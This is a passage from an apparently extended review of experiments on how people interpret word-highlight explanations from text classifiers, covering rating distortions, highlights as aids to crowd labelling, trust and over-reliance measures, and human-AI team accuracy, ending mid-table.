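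Naming the predicted class tells readers what the highlighted words are evidence for. It also lets them copy the classifier's answer, so a designer who wants people to read the text for themselves may prefer to leave the class out.

### How people read a coloured word

Readers may misjudge the scores even when the display contains all the information they need. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English online reviews and told them that a model was judging the sentiment. Each word had a red background, and a deeper red meant a higher score. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model.

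The scores were random and each participant saw a different set, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length, meaning or position. If participants had read only the colour, those properties would not have affected their ratings.

Schuff and colleagues analysed 7,442 ratings with a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and allows for some people giving higher ratings than others. Six cut points divide the continuous scale of this sum into the seven possible ratings. In this experiment the cut points are about 2 units apart, so a shift of 2 units changes the rating by roughly one point.

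They repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and real scores. They computed these scores with integrated gradients for an English sentiment model. The table gives F values, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance variation, not how many points it shifts the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
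|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of colour | 728.9 | 148.1 | Significant |
| Word length | 4.2 | 3.9 | Significant |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 1.8 | Not significant |
| Repeated exposure | 2.1 | 2.5 | Not significant |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | 4.4 | 0.0 | Significant |

Depth of colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the display as intended, but the other factors distorted their reading. All the English effects in the first column had p-values of 0.0001 or less.

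Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise probably comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. In German, which has longer words, the ratings levelled off at around 15 characters instead of falling.

Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that long sentences contain a wider range of colours, so people hesitate to give a very high rating when they aren't sure they have seen the deepest red. The same red also got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were redder. This rank effect suggests that people compare colours within a sentence, and one participant reported counting four levels of colour and rating the third darkest accordingly.

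Participants gave higher ratings as they saw more sentences. The English speakers' ratings showed no sign of levelling off after 150 sentences, while the German speakers' ratings reached a plateau about halfway through the experiment. The researchers think people rate cautiously at first to leave room for stronger cases. Someone new to highlights may therefore judge a score differently from someone who has seen a hundred of them.

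The third experiment was less able to detect the smaller effects because each participant saw ordinary colours on only 50 sentences, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Sentence length and exposure may have had effects that went undetected.

Some distortions came from the reader's own view of the text. In the first experiment, words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. People seem to answer the easier question of whether the word matters to them. In the German experiment, readers rated words in capitals 1.9 units higher than lower-case words, or about one rating point, though with a wide margin of error. An initial capital raised the rating by about a quarter of a point.

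### Two attempts at correction

Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the colours to cancel the expected distortion. Their program does this in four steps:

1. It uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word will seem, given its colour, its length, the sentence and the other factors.
2. It predicts how important the word's original colour would seem in a fixed reference context.
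3. If the first prediction is higher, it makes the word slightly paler. If it is lower, it makes the word slightly redder.
4. It moves to the next word and goes round the sentence repeatedly, in ever smaller steps, because changing one colour alters the rank of the others.

For example, if the model predicts 3.6 for a word and 3.0 for its colour in the reference context, the program makes the word paler. This adjustment removed 95 per cent of the predicted distortion in "Great people!", but that figure comes from the same model that produced the adjustment, so it doesn't show how people read the new colours.

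The other correction replaced colours with a bar chart. Every word gets a bar of the same width, separate from the text, so a long word no longer gets a larger mark. The top and bottom of the chart show the highest and lowest possible scores.

The 60 participants in the third experiment saw 50 sentences with each display. Word length no longer affected the ratings with bars, but it still did with adjusted colours, in a different but equally distorting way. The adjusted colours produced a flat curve for repeated exposure, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. This evidence is weak, since exposure had no significant effect on ratings with the ordinary colours in that experiment either.

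Bars also lowered ratings overall by 0.6 units (about 0.4 of a rating point), and adjusted colours raised them by 1.1 units (about 0.7 of a point). Neither shift is an error in itself, because nobody knows the correct rating for a given red. Most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to one another, but the rank effect persisted.

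### Neighbouring words

Readers rarely take in one word at a time. "York", for example, means little without "New". In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They showed 100 crowdworkers 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told them that the model separated facts from non-facts. The rating question was the same as before. Of the participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from a language model.

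The researchers compared neighbours on the left and right, and neighbours inside and outside a phrase. They counted two words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. Two kinds of influence appeared:

- **Assimilation:** a dark neighbour makes the word seem more important. If "New" is dark red and "York" is a medium red, readers overrate "York".
- **Contrast:** a dark neighbour makes the word seem less important. If "since" is dark red in "New York since", readers underrate "York".

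With random scores, the left neighbour within a phrase produced assimilation, and neighbours on either side but outside the phrase produced contrast. The right neighbour within a phrase had no significant effect. With SHAP values, however, the right neighbour within a phrase produced assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when it was a medium colour. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on each other.

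The experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words can affect how people read a word's score, but designers can't use them to predict the direction of the effect. Two of the three significant results with random scores were close to the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as proof that the effect exists in one setting. They question whether displays should keep scoring single words, though they did not test a display that scores phrases.

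The study also repeated the earlier tests. Word length, repeated exposure and capital letters affected the ratings with both random scores and SHAP values. Sentence length had no significant effect with random scores, so the 2022 finding about sentence length is less certain.

Schuff's doctoral dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (2024), puts this line of work under the heading "Heatmaps Considered Harmful", which is a stronger claim than the results warrant. In Jacovi's experiment with random scores, the F value was 581 for depth of colour and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect. Readers who only need to find the most important words will probably manage with colours, but those who have to compare two words of similar colour could easily misjudge which is more important.

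### When a correct highlight looks wrong

A reader can also understand what a word's colour means and still not believe it. In some classifiers for product reviews, "problems" is evidence for the positive class because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and a classifier that scores single words can't distinguish these phrases from complaints. In reviews of car parts, "fit" is evidence for the negative class because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

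In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) found such words automatically. They trained a logistic regression for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 reviews per category, and took the 200 words with the strongest weights for each class. They then used BART, a language model that can estimate whether one text follows from another, to estimate how likely each word was to convey positive sentiment in that category. A word is paradoxical if the classifier treats it as positive but BART's probability is below 0.2, or if the classifier treats it as negative but the probability is above 0.8.

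To check BART's estimates, 300 participants each judged ten words by intuition alone, giving five judgements for each of 600 words. Their judgements correlated with BART's probabilities at 0.91, so a developer can use a language model to flag words likely to puzzle readers before anyone sees the display.

The same participants then tried to make sense of four puzzling words each. Some of the words were paradoxical, and others had no obvious sentiment. One group of 50 got no help, and the other five groups got one or two of these tools:

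- a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews that contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- typical phrases for each class, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes"

To find the phrases, a program starts from the word in a training review and adds neighbouring words until BART predicts the sentiment with at least 80 per cent confidence. The program then picks common phrases that differ in meaning.

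Without help, participants chose the same class as the classifier half the time, which is no better than guessing. In only a quarter of cases, they chose that class and also agreed that the system should treat the word as strong evidence. The table shows which tools significantly improved on this, and which helped people describe valid situations where a reviewer would use the word that way.

| Tools | Correct class | Correct class and accepted as evidence | Valid situations |
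|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers than the group without tools, but they did not find the system easier to understand, more helpful or more trustworthy. Showing phrases with a pie chart improved all of these opinions and all three outcomes in the table. No tool made people more confident in their answers.

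Every word in this test was a sound predictor, so people were always right to accept it as evidence. A tool that led people to accept any word would have done just as well. If a classifier had learned to treat an actor's name as a negative sign because he appeared in several bad films, a pie chart for his name would show mostly negative reviews and make the shortcut look justified. Qu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will accept a statistical pattern without understanding it. A fairer test would include words that the classifier ought not to use.

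The participants also judged words without seeing them in a highlighted review. The classifier counts "problems" as positive evidence even in the review "Problems since the first day". A note that customers often write "no problems" would explain the weight but not fit this sentence, so the note has to make clear that it describes other reviews. It also has to match the product category, because "minutes" counts as positive for car parts, where it suggests quick installation, and as negative for pet supplies, where it often describes how soon a product broke.

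### Written explanations of fake reviews

The 166 shoppers in the fake-review study by Naveed and colleagues saw six product reviews, each with highlighted words and a written explanation side by side. They compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
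| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The preference is large, but participants were mostly expressing one overall preference rather than rating six qualities independently. Satisfaction and ease of understanding correlated at 0.99, and every pair of the first five qualities correlated at 0.87 or more. The statistical tests also treated the 996 sets of ratings as separate observations, although each person gave six of them. This makes the averages look more precise than they are, but it is unlikely to explain such a large preference.

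Naveed and colleagues based the written explanations on users' ideas of a fake review rather than on the classifier's computation, so the ratings do not measure how faithful the explanations are to the classifier. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews. The interviewees distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and repeated urging to buy, and trusted plain language and a balance of good and bad points. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and gave reasons in those terms. They then used a second prompt to turn the reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers.

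The highlights came from a different classifier, through layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the input words. Participants therefore compared explanations of two systems, and one of the texts came from a prompt that asked for persuasion. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study can't show whether its explanations would have been as convincing when it was wrong.

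The published example shows why shoppers preferred the text. A shopper learns from the written explanation that the reviewer bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The shopper can check this contradiction, whether or not a classifier used it, and coloured words can't express it. The highlighted version was also unnecessarily hard to read because the review appeared without capitals or punctuation.

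Participants found the highlights arbitrary and asked for fewer of them, with short notes on why each word mattered. Some found the written explanations too long and suggested combining them with the highlights. A few liked the highlights because they were quick.

### Display rules and the evidence for them

| Rule | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Use bars when readers need to compare words closely | Word length affected ratings in all five experiments by Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues. Bars removed the effect in the one that tested them | Strong for the distortion, moderate for the remedy |
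| Give new users practice before relying on their judgement of colours | Ratings rose or shifted with exposure in four of the five experiments | Strong for the shift, but none of them tested practice as a remedy |
| Leave words with scores near zero unmarked | Participants' comments suggest that they see a clear difference between faint colour and none | Weak |
| Give a phrase such as "New York" one colour, with a score computed for the whole phrase | Neighbours affected ratings with random scores and SHAP values, but in different ways | Weak, because the experiments did not test phrase displays |
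| Explain puzzling words with typical phrases and a count of the training reviews in each class | This combination did best among 300 participants | Moderate for words that are sound predictors, none for the classifier's mistakes |
| Add short notes to a few highlights, and base the notes on tested scores | Shoppers strongly preferred text and asked for such notes | Strong for the preference, none for better decisions |
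| Use two colours and name the predicted class when readers have to judge a prediction | One colour makes "dull" and "superb" look alike | A matter of logic, which these experiments did not test |

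## Highlights as an aid to labelling books and film reviews

Companies and researchers pay people to label texts, either to train a classifier or to check its output. Highlighting the right words should make this work faster and more accurate. Schmidt and Biessmann found that highlights did both when crowdworkers sorted book descriptions and film reviews. Two years later, a team that included Schmidt ran a similar task on film reviews with a different classifier and found that highlights made people less accurate.

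### An experiment with a hidden classifier

Schmidt and Biessmann hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, workers read a book's product description and chose one of nine categories for the book. The descriptions came from a private collection of 744,463 books. In the other task, workers decided whether a film review from the site IMDb was positive or negative. The 1,024 reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, with 128 for each rating from one to four stars (negative) and from seven to ten (positive).

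For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF word values. On texts held back from training, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.86 for books and 0.87 for films. Workers saw either a plain text or the same text with three words marked in yellow, but not the classifier or its predictions. Either LIME chose the words, using random deletions, or COVAR chose them, using their association with predictions across many texts.

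Nine workers labelled each text, and the software chose one of the three conditions at random for each label. The timer started when a worker clicked a button to reveal the text. The researchers discarded texts in which a repeated word would have produced more than three marks. With these controls, the differences between conditions most likely come from the highlights.

| Task | Measure | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
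|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Accuracy | 61.67% | 64.50% | 65.87% |
| Books | Seconds per text | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Films | Accuracy | 78.01% | 81.72% | 84.52% |
| Films | Seconds per text | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |

Both kinds of highlight improved both averages on each task, and the differences between conditions were statistically significant. The gains on books varied widely by category. In category 7 (the paper numbers the categories but doesn't name them), accuracy rose from 39.87 per cent without highlights to 54.90 per cent with COVAR. In category 6, which was about as hard, it rose only from 40.47 to 42.76 per cent.

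The paper's text also overstates the results in its table. According to the text, accuracy improved in every book category, but in category 9 it fell from 85.33 to 83.75 per cent with LIME. The text also mentions only one category in which highlights did not save time. In the table, labelling took longer than with plain text in categories 1 and 3 with LIME, and in categories 1 and 9 with COVAR. Most of these differences are tiny, but COVAR added 1.2 seconds in category 1.

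Workers had the most difficulty with negative film reviews. Without highlights, they correctly labelled 87 per cent of the positive reviews but, judging by the average, only about 69 per cent of the negative ones. COVAR raised these figures to 92 and 77 per cent. Many of the mistakes probably came from haste. A mid-length review has about 120 words, which most adults need around half a minute to read, but workers without highlights took nine seconds.

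### What "more than doubled" means

Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that highlights can more than double productivity. The claim rests on the information transfer rate, which combines accuracy and speed in one number. It is the mutual information between two sets of labels, A and B, divided by the average time per label, t:

rate = I(A; B) / t

Mutual information measures how much one label tells you about the other. In bits, it is the sum, over every pair of labels a and b, of

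p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of texts with label a in the first set and label b in the second. With two equally common classes, a perfect label carries one bit about the truth and a coin toss carries none. If a worker has accuracy q and makes mistakes equally often on both classes, each label carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. At 78.01 per cent accuracy, that is 0.240 bits, and at 84.52 per cent it is 0.378. The gain of 6.5 percentage points therefore multiplies the information per label by 1.58. Workers also needed 6.66 seconds instead of 8.91, which multiplies the number of labels per hour by 1.34. The product is 2.11, so most of the doubling comes from the way the measure rewards accuracy.

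| Films | Bits per label | Bits per second | Published rate | Correct labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.240 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 315 |
| LIME | 0.314 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 410 |
| COVAR | 0.378 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 457 |

The published rates are slightly higher because workers made mistakes more often on one class than the other. Using the separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews gives the published rates of 0.028 and 0.060.

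The last column shows a more familiar measure of productivity, the number of correct labels a worker produces per hour. COVAR raises it by 45 per cent, which is a large gain but well short of double. The information rate is the better guide if several workers label each text and a program combines their votes, because a vote that is barely better than chance adds little. If each text gets only one label, an employer will care more about the number of correct labels and the share of wrong ones.

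The doubling also applies only to COVAR on films. LIME raised the rate on films by 68 per cent. On books, COVAR raised the rate by 19 per cent, from 0.165 to 0.197 bits per second, and the number of correct labels per hour by 14 per cent.

Schmidt and Biessmann also computed the rate between workers' labels and the classifier's predictions, as a measure of how intuitively people understand the model. For film reviews, it rose from 0.020 bits per second without highlights to 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR. But the workers were trying to label reviews correctly, not to predict what a classifier would do. Highlights that make workers more likely to choose the classifier's label raise this rate even if the workers learn nothing about the classifier.

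In a separate test on books, the researchers highlighted randomly chosen words. The information rate was 4.5 per cent lower than without highlights, so yellow marks alone don't explain the gains. The paper doesn't report accuracy or times for this test, or specify which of the two rates fell.

### A ratio meant to detect over-reliance

Dividing one rate by the other gives what Schmidt and Biessmann call the trust coefficient:

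trust coefficient = rate with the model's predictions / rate with the true labels

A value above one means workers' labels carry more information about the classifier's predictions than about the truth. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance.

| Task | Random words | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Films | not tested | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

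LIME and COVAR barely changed the coefficient for books, but COVAR moved it to 1.215 for films. The highlights that helped workers most therefore also made them more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

If both rates use the same average time, the time cancels, so the coefficient doesn't reflect how long people spend on a decision. A group that deliberates for a minute would have the same coefficient as a group that gives the same labels in five seconds. This would contradict the paper's claim that the coefficient reflects decision time as well as people's agreement with the model.

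The threshold of one is also a weak test, because a worker can follow many wrong predictions and still stay below it. Suppose a classifier labels 87 per cent of reviews correctly and makes mistakes equally often on both classes. A worker who labels every review correctly then has a coefficient of 0.44, and a worker who always copies the classifier has one of 2.26. LIME's 0.961 on films counts as harmless by the paper's standard, but it is far above the 0.713 for plain text.

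The published figures allow a rough estimate of what happened on the reviews that the classifier got wrong. Multiplying the rate with the model's predictions by the average time gives 0.178 bits per label without highlights and 0.480 with COVAR. If disagreements were spread evenly over the two classes, workers agreed with the classifier on about 74 per cent of reviews without highlights and 88 per cent with COVAR. Let a be this agreement, h the workers' accuracy and m the classifier's accuracy. The share of all reviews on which a worker followed a wrong prediction is

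(a − h + 1 − m) / 2

With the classifier's accuracy m at 0.87, workers gave the same wrong label as the classifier on about 4.6 per cent of all reviews without highlights and 8.4 per cent with COVAR highlights. These are roughly 35 and 65 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Per 100 reviews, COVAR led to about ten more correct labels where the classifier was right and four more wrong labels where it was wrong. The estimate assumes that the classifier was as accurate on these 1,024 reviews as on its full test set, but the pattern holds under modest changes to that assumption.

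This trade was worthwhile because the classifier, at about 87 per cent, was more accurate on film reviews than any of the three groups of workers. A classifier less accurate than its users could influence them just as much and make their labels worse. An employer who wanted only the most accurate film labels could have used the classifier's predictions without paying any workers, though the workers with COVAR were more accurate than the classifier on positive reviews, at 92 per cent compared with 88.

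*Closing the Loop* (2023) uses a simpler check for the same problem. Annotators looked for sponsored posts on social media using ChatGPT's explanations and highlighted words. They did not see ChatGPT's label, but the explanation could reveal it, so the study examined whether explanations increased agreement with that label. Agreement also rises when annotators become more accurate, because ChatGPT is usually right. Counting how often they repeat ChatGPT's mistakes separates this gain in accuracy from the influence of its label.

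### The more helpful words were probably less faithful

Both classifiers in the 2019 experiment were linear, so Schmidt and Biessmann could have calculated each word's exact contribution to the output. Because they did not include a condition that highlighted the three words with the largest contributions, the experiment compares the two methods only with each other and with plain text.

Mardaoui and Garreau's results suggest that LIME ranks words much as a linear model's weights do. COVAR produced the higher accuracy on both tasks, even though it can highlight a word that has no weight in the model, like "Monty" in the earlier example. This may be because it picks words that are typical of a class across many texts, which a hurried reader recognizes at once, whereas a linear model can give a large weight to a rarer, less obvious word. The researchers did not compare the chosen words, so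 this is a guess.

### The film task with a stronger classifier

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared three displays: plain text, highlighted words and highlighted sentences. Their classifier was BERT, a neural language model, which labelled 92 per cent of held-out film reviews correctly. Crowdworkers on Toloka labelled either film reviews or Wikipedia articles, sorting the articles into promotional and neutral. Both highlighted displays marked the top-scored tenth of the text, and the software cut a sentence short if it exceeded that limit. Each worker labelled 50 texts, all in the same display.

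| Task | Display | Accuracy | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Plain text | 0.87 | 42.2 |
| Films | Words | 0.80 | 41.7 |
| Films | Sentences | 0.84 | 42.1 |
| Wikipedia | Plain text | 0.62 | 45.8 |
| Wikipedia | Words | 0.61 | 62.7 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences | 0.65 | 40.9 |

On film reviews, highlighted words lowered the workers' accuracy by seven percentage points and saved almost no time. The information rate fell from 0.009 to 0.005. BERT was more accurate than the workers, as the logistic regression had been in 2019, so a classifier's highlights may not help users even when it is more accurate than they are.

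The film result is less certain than the 2,150 labels suggest, because they came from 43 people who gave 50 labels each, with 15 people in the plain-text group and 13 in the word group. The overall difference in accuracy was significant (p = 0.001), but the test treated every label as a separate observation. A few careless workers in the word group could account for much of the gap. The 2019 experiment was less vulnerable to this because the software drew a new condition for every label.

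Zafar and colleagues prefer highlighting sentences to highlighting words and state that sentence highlights significantly improved accuracy on the Wikipedia task, but their own test found no significant difference among the three displays (p = 0.19). On film reviews, sentence highlights did better than word highlights (p = 0.03), but this missed the stricter threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set for multiple comparisons, and sentence highlights did worse than plain text. The 17-second delay with highlighted words on Wikipedia is also uncertain, because times varied greatly within groups of only 12 people.

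### Model highlights against random colours

In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) criticized the statistical analysis in the 2019 paper and adapted its design. Staff at a data science consultancy labelled 100 texts each. One group judged the sentiment of film reviews, and two other groups assigned films to one of two genres. The software shaded words in blue according to LIME, SHAP, attention weights or random numbers, and each participant saw all four kinds of shading.

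On the sentiment task, people took 11.21 seconds with random colours and 10.52 to 10.83 seconds with the three methods. Accuracy was between 95.2 and 96.4 per cent throughout. On one genre task, the methods saved 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, but people were less accurate with SHAP than with random colours (80.0 against 83.0 per cent). On the other genre task, none of the methods saved a significant amount of time.

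These savings are small, and they overstate the benefit of highlights if random colours slow people down, as the 2019 check suggests they might. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the highlights never pointed to a wrong label. The study supports the claim that model-based colours are better than arbitrary ones for quick labelling, but it didn't include plain text for comparison, so it can't show whether either is better than no colours.

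Attention did as well as the other two methods here and had the shortest average time on sentiment. It had ranked below LIME, however, in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests on film reviews.

### Good and bad highlights

In most of these experiments, the quality of the highlights depends on both the classifier and the attribution method. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, controlled quality directly. They asked crowdworkers to mark the passages that supported a decision, and two researchers graded each passage as useful or not. Other workers then saw either plain text or highlighted documents, with useful highlights in none, a third, two thirds or all of the documents. The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers. Some judged whether the study in a research abstract involved older adults,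 or whether it involved technology for online social contact. Others judged whether an Amazon review was about a book.

Workers were faster with useful highlights than with plain text, but not significantly more accurate. On the Amazon reviews, the median decision time fell from 15.62 to 9.45 seconds when all highlights were useful, and median accuracy stayed at 94 per cent. When only a third of the highlights were useful, accuracy on these reviews was significantly lower than with plain text.

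Speed was a poor sign of good highlights. On the technology question, the group whose highlights were all useless was the fastest, with a median of 18.51 seconds against 32.52 for plain text. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers learned to ignore the highlights, but that would explain a return to the plain-text time, not a saving of 14 seconds. Where this group's highlights were misleading rather than just irrelevant, the F1 score was 0.33, compared with 0.72 for plain text, so at least some of the faster labelling was much less accurate.

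Highlights saved the most time when workers judged six long abstracts per page rather than three. With mostly useful highlights, the median time fell from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds, or 44 per cent, and median accuracy remained at 67 per cent. However, 41 per cent of the workers offered the highlighted version took the job, compared with 23 per cent of those offered plain text, so the two groups may have differed in patience or commitment. The higher uptake also helps anyone who struggles to find workers.

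A further experiment replaced the human highlights with sentences and phrases chosen by two summarizing programs and a question-answering model. Only 18 to 62 per cent of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question. All three programs saved time on the technology question, but none did on the other two. When Ramírez and colleagues combined the workers' labels, each program's highlights gave a lower F1 score than plain text on all three questions. The result shows that automatic highlights can save time but make labels less accurate. It is not direct evidence against LIME or COVAR, because the three programs tested here did not explain a classifier's prediction.

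### Professional moderators

Experienced staff might gain less from highlights than crowdworkers, since they already know what to look for. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested this with 25 Snapchat content moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats: the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, and the post with tagged passages. The coloured tags marked, for example, a group as the "target" and an insult as a "dehumanizing comparison". The researchers rotated the order of the formats and the sets of posts.

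Tagged passages saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, 7.4 per cent of the 18.14-second average, without a significant change in accuracy. Showing the policy rule alone did not save time, and most moderators consulted it only when in doubt. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three had seen the tagged format first, and Calabrese and colleagues suspect that they were still getting used to unfamiliar kinds of posts.

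A saving of 7.4 per cent matters on a large platform, but it depended on better explanations than software could produce. The best available model for generating such tags had an F1 score of about 53 per cent, so the researchers used tags made by people. They deliberately attached wrong explanations to 10 per cent of the posts and included another 10 per cent that broke no rule. Moderators complained about the errors even at that level of quality. The tags also showed the role of each passage, which a word score does not.

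### Why the gain on films did not carry over

The savings in time have been more consistent than the gains in accuracy. In two later studies, useful passages and tags made people faster, though not on every task, and neither study found a significant improvement in accuracy over plain text. The exception is the 2019 experiment, where accuracy on films rose from 78 to nearly 85 per cent, possibly because of the experiment's conditions.

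The most likely explanation is how carefully people read. Reviews in the dataset that Zafar and colleagues used average 232 words, and their workers spent about 42 seconds on each, which is roughly 5.5 words per second. The 2019 workers read about 13 words per second. Someone who skims at that pace misses words like "dull", and three highlights can draw attention to them. The highlights add little for people who have read the whole review, and those readers may give them too much weight. The accuracies on plain text fit this explanation: the skimmers scored 78 per cent and the slower readers 87 per cent.

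The number of marks may also matter. Three highlighted words stand out in a short review, but highlighting a tenth of a 232-word review marks about 23 words, scattered over several sentences. The studies also differed in their classifiers, attribution methods, platforms and payment, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. Ramírez and colleagues found no such pattern. In their study, highlights saved time on the easy Amazon question and the hard technology question, but not on the equally hard question about older adults.

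An employer can test highlights on a particular task before relying on them. The pilot should use texts with known labels, randomly choose plain text, highlights or random marks for each label, and report accuracy separately for the texts that the classifier gets right and wrong. If the classifier is wrong 13 per cent of the time and each display receives 1,000 labels, about 130 of them will be for texts it gets wrong. The standard error for accuracy on those texts is then around four percentage points, or somewhat more if a few workers supply most of the labels. This is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the one estimated for COVAR on films.

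## Highlights as an aid to accepting or rejecting a prediction

When workers label texts without seeing the classifier's prediction, the highlights give them only a clue to it. In many applications, however, the software shows its prediction and the user decides whether to accept it, as when a reviewer confirms the code predicted for an accident report.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Users then accept or reject each prediction. The table shows, with invented figures, how many of their decisions are correct.

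| Predictions | Correct decisions without highlights | Correct decisions with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right ones | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| 20 wrong ones | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| All 100 | 82 | 82 |

With the highlights, users accepted four more right predictions and four more wrong ones. These changes cancel out in the last row, which therefore shows no effect. The share of wrong predictions that users accepted, which measures over-reliance, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

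Whether such a change helps overall depends on how often the classifier is right. If m is the classifier's accuracy, r the users' accuracy on right predictions and w their accuracy on wrong ones, their overall accuracy is

m × r + (1 − m) × w

In the example, highlights add 5 percentage points to r and subtract 20 from w, so the two effects cancel at an m of 0.8. For the accident-report system, m was 0.84 for body parts and 0.69 for sources of injury. If highlights changed r and w by the same amounts there, the share of correct decisions by reviewers would rise by 1 percentage point for body parts and fall by almost 3 for sources. The calculation assumes reviewers are no more suspicious of the less accurate predictions about sources.

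One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. If accepting a wrong prediction is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm in the invented example rises from 58 to 74 units, although accuracy stays the same.

### When the model would do better alone

Many researchers have reported that explanations make people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed such studies and found that, in almost all of them, the model alone would have done better than the people using it. The table shows the results of Lai and Tan's experiment, in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and three others from the review.

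| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In the 2019 experiment, help from the model raised accuracy by 23.5 percentage points. But people who accepted a random 83 per cent of the model's predictions and reversed the rest would also have scored about 74.6 per cent. The gain therefore doesn't show that participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones. They would have scored 87.0 per cent by accepting every prediction.

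None of these four teams did better than the model alone, so none achieved complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the performance gap between the models and people was too large. If people make nearly all the mistakes the model makes, and many more, they have little chance of correcting it. A large gap doesn't rule out complementary performance, however, because people who make different mistakes from the model can still catch some of its mistakes. The gain over people alone also matters wherever the law requires a person to decide, but it isn't evidence that people add anything to the model.

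### A test with evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which the model was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test.

In pilot studies, people without help labelled 87 per cent of beer reviews and 85 per cent of book reviews correctly. For each review task, the researchers picked 50 unambiguous reviews on which their classifier, a neural language model, was right 84 per cent of the time. On the 20 law questions, the model answered 65 per cent correctly and people in the pilot 67 per cent. Participants in the review tasks earned a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent, so copying the classifier was not enough to earn it. After each review, they learned whether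 they had been right.

The baseline group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. The network's original confidence figures were unreliable, so the researchers had first adjusted them to match how often it was right. In the review tasks, other groups saw the same information plus one of these displays:

- **One class:** highlights for the predicted class, chosen with LIME.
- **Two classes:** highlights for both classes, in different colours.
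- **Adaptive:** highlights for both classes if confidence was below about 89 per cent, and for the predicted class otherwise.
- **Adaptive, by an expert:** the same rule, but with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen.

The adaptive display rests on the idea that a model is more often wrong when it is unsure. This was true here: seven of the eight wrong predictions in each set of reviews fell below the threshold. For the law questions, the researchers used short written explanations instead, because highlights can't easily express a logical argument.

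These are the average accuracies for beer reviews.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.82 |
| Classifier alone | 0.84 |
| People with prediction and confidence | 0.89 |
| People with prediction, confidence and one-class highlights | 0.88 |

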